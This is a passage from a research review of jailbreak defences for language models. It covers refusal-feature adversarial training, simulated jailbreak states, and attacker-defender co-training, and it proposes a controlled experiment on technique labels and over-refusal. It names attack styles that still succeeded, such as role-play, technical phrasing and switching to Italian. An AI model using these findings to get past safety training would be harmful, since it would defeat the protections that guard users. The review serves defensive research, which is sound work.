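
### Suppressing or simulating the internal signal

Two other methods need no wrapped prompts for training. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, built on earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's internal numbers. They found that four attack methods all shifted models away from this direction, and that restoring it disabled most of the attacks. Their method, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse even when this signal is missing:

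1. Average the model's internal numbers over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference is the *refusal feature*, r.
2. Remove r from some harmful requests as the model processes them, and train the model to refuse anyway.
3. Recalculate r every four training steps, because training changes the model.

If p is the probability of removing the feature and L is the loss on the refusal, the loss for harmful requests is:

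p × L(refusal, given h − r) + (1 − p) × L(refusal, given h)

The model also trains on harmless requests with ordinary answers, without suppressing the feature. Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same examples, which isolates the effect of suppressing the feature. The attack success rates below are averages over four attack methods, none of which the researchers used to write the training prompts.

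| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, ReFAT | XSTest answered, original | XSTest answered, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 7.8% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.9% | 41.6% | 18.4% | 92.4% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.8% | 26.5% | 9.2% | 89.2% | 88.7% |

Compared with ordinary training, ReFAT roughly halved attack success on two models and cut it by about two thirds on Gemma. It added little over-refusal on XSTest, but this was an easy test because the training set included 150 other XSTest prompts. Yu and colleagues didn't report results for harmless wrapped prompts, on which the WildJailbreak models over-refused most.

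Some successful attacks on the ReFAT version of Llama made it answer in Italian or in informal English. The researchers had calculated the refusal feature from ordinary English prompts, so the method may protect less well against obfuscation that changes the language.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a method that simulates the effect of a jailbreak inside the model. It starts from the internal states produced by harmful requests the model refuses. An inner training step shifts these states in varied directions to imitate those a successful attack would produce. The method finds these directions without using any jailbreak prompts. An outer step trains a separate steering mechanism to push the simulated states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. The two steps alternate, so the simulated attacks keep changing as the defence improves.

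Attack success was mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreak. The over-refusal rate is less certain. A machine-written summary of *Steering Beyond the Support* gives false refusal rates of 16% to 23% on harmless prompts that sound harmful, which is a substantial drawback if the figures are right. The same summary lists encoded text as a possible gap, since shifting a model's internal states on ordinary requests may not reproduce what happens when it reads a cipher.

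### Training an attacker and a defender together

A fixed training set can't include attacks that people invent later. To address this, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model to find new weaknesses, then trained a defender model on the prompts that had worked, in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. They repeated this cycle twice and tested each pair of models on 100 new harmful goals. They counted an attack as successful if any of eight prompts worked.

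| Stage | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Trained attacker against the original defender | 73% |
| Same attacker after the first defender update | 4% |
| Improved attacker against that defender | 9% |
| Same attacker after the second defender update | 7% |

Almost all of the improvement came in the first round. The change from 9% to 7% is only two goals and could be chance.

Wang and colleagues also tested five attacks that they had not used to start the attacker's training. The average success rate fell from 20.75% to 7.85%, but nearly all of this drop came from one attack, whose success rate fell from 100% to 96% after the first update and to 38% after the second. The other four already had low success rates, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks in general.

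The defender's average score on general tests barely changed, but its accuracy on school maths fell from 75.4% to 68.5%. Its scores on one programming test and on detecting hate speech rose. The researchers included XSTest in training to discourage over-refusal, but the main results include no over-refusal score.

The attacker named a strategy for each attack, and the researchers grouped these names into categories to see which kinds of attack still worked. Fiction and role-play made up about 25% of successful strategies in the first round and under 5% in the second. Neutral technical language and indirect questions were the most common in the second round. The defender trained on the successful attacks paired with refusals, along with general chat examples and the XSTest prompts. None of this data had technique labels.

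In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both an attacker and a defender. They first trained the attacker on the 20 rewriting techniques from SORRY-Bench. The defender's reward depended only on whether its answer was safe and whether it had correctly refused or complied. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of harmful answers to the disguised requests in WildGuardTest fell from 36.5% to 2.3%.

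The guard model that judged this test also supplied the training reward, so the defender may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and five automated attacks not used in training, attack success rates fell from 43.9–75.0% to 11.3–54.7%. The defence still helped, but much less than the first result suggests.

Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the method. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on wrapped prompts from WildJailbreak and on XSTest.

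| Training | Harmful wrapped, answered | Harmless wrapped, answered | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Defender trained without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker stays fixed | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker has no initial training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method stopped fewer of these attacks than any reduced version, but it answered more harmless wrapped prompts. The defender trained without an attacker answered nearly every XSTest prompt but refused half of the harmless wrapped ones, which repeats the pattern from WildJailbreak. Anyone who compared the versions only by counting successful attacks would have picked the wrong one for most uses.

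### Labels that remain in label-free training

These methods avoid training on technique labels, but they still use other information.

| Method | Harmful or safe labels | Plain request behind each wrapper | Technique categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Yes | Yes, to supply the refusal | To write the prompts |
| Consistency training | To choose suitable requests | Yes | Not needed in training |
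| ReFAT | Yes | No wrapped prompts | None |
| Simulated jailbreak states | Yes | No wrapped prompts | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as the attacker's goal | To start the attacker and chart its progress |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as the attacker's starting point | To start the attacker |

A team can therefore use technique categories to widen its training set, include them in the training answers, or reserve them for testing, and each use needs its own evidence.

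### A matched comparison

The comparison suggested earlier for technique labels uses copies of one model that differ only in what they write before the final answer. Here, it also needs shuffled labels and a label-free defence. Every copy trains on the same prompts, harm labels and final answers.

| Version | Text before the final answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No label | A neutral sentence about the topic | Controls for extra text |
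| True technique | The techniques in this prompt | Measures the value of technique labels |
| Shuffled technique | The techniques from another prompt | Tests whether the label has to fit the prompt |
| True intent | The aim of this prompt | Measures the value of intent labels |
| Shuffled intent | The aim of another prompt | Tests whether the intent has to fit the prompt |
| Label-free defence | The same neutral sentence | Compares labels with ReFAT or consistency training |

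The added texts should all be about the same length. Technique labels should be shuffled separately within the harmful and harmless prompts, and both groups should use the same techniques equally often. Otherwise, even a shuffled label could reveal whether a prompt is likely to be harmful.

Comparing true labels with the neutral sentence measures how much the labels help. Comparing true labels with shuffled ones could exaggerate the benefit, because training a model to write false descriptions may make the model worse. But if the shuffled labels do as well as the true ones, the content of the labels isn't responsible for the gain.

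Equal compute means the same total calculation, not the same number of training steps. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes through the model for each one in ordinary training, so a team can equalize compute by giving the other versions more steps.

For the main test, the team leaves one technique family out of training and repeats the experiment for each family. It also has to remove prompts that combine the missing family with another. Each trained model then faces four kinds of test prompt:

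| | Familiar technique | Left-out technique |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Resistance to known wrappers | Resistance to new wrappers |
| **Harmless request in the same wrapper** | Over-refusal on known wrappers | Over-refusal on new wrappers |

The test should also include plain harmful requests and harmless requests that contain alarming words. A team that trains without technique labels still needs those labels for the test, because it can't hold out a family of attacks without knowing which prompts belong to it.

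The team should compare the versions at the same rate of over-refusal. If one version blocks 95% of attacks and refuses 20% of harmless prompts, while another blocks 90% and refuses 3%, the first may just be more prone to refuse. Training each version with several proportions of harmless examples shows how its attack success rate varies with over-refusal, so the team can compare the versions at, say, 5% over-refusal. Finally, the team should train a new attacker against each version with the same budget, as Shah and colleagues did.

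A team needs about 3,200 independent harmful prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attack success from 10% to 8%. Testing every version on the same prompts usually reduces that number. Variants of one request don't count as independent prompts. Each version also needs several training runs.

### The cost of a label

The comparison above gives every version the same number of prompts, but a real team has a fixed budget. If B is the budget, c the cost of making a prompt and its answer, and ℓ the cost of labelling it, the team can afford:

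n = B / (c + ℓ)

Suppose the budget is $3,000 and each prompt costs $0.10 to make. These are invented prices.

| Kind of label | Cost per label | Prompts the team can afford |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30,000 |
| Machine label | $0.01 | About 27,300 |
| Two people, one minute each at $30 an hour | $1.00 | About 2,700 |

To justify its cost, a human-labelled set would have to give better results than an unlabelled set eleven times its size. In the WildJailbreak experiments, 2,000 safety examples clearly improved the model, but it needed up to 60,000 to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time. Adding unlabelled prompts can therefore keep helping well beyond the first few thousand. Once more prompts stop helping, the money may be better spent on labels.

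Labeling takes much less work when a team generates its own prompts, because the team already knows the plain request and the technique it asked for. The team still has to check a sample, since the model that writes the prompts may fail to follow an instruction or add a technique the team didn't ask for.

The comparison should therefore be run once with equal numbers of prompts, to test whether labels improve what the model learns, and again with equal budgets, to test whether they are worth their cost.

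### The closest published studies

| Study | What it matches | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | The starting model and general training data | Versions with labels, and versions that leave out a single kind of prompt |
| Irpan and colleagues | The source requests for both kinds of consistency training | Versions with labels, and tests on separate left-out families |
| Yu and colleagues | The training examples, with and without suppressing the refusal feature | Versions with labels, and harmless wrapped prompts |
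| Shah and colleagues | The training pairs, with a new attacker for each defended model | Versions with labels, equal output length, and a direct test of over-refusal |
| Wen and colleagues | The starting model, with parts of the method removed | Versions with labels, and comparison at equal over-refusal |

The AIMS experiments use matched prompts and add intents, but they don't include technique labels or shuffled labels. Intent-FT's main comparison changes both the prompts and the labels.

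WildJailbreak would be a practical starting point for the missing experiment. It already contains harmful and harmless prompts in similar wrappers, and its makers chose the tactics for each wrapped prompt. If they recorded those choices, a team could add true and shuffled technique labels with little work beyond checking a sample.
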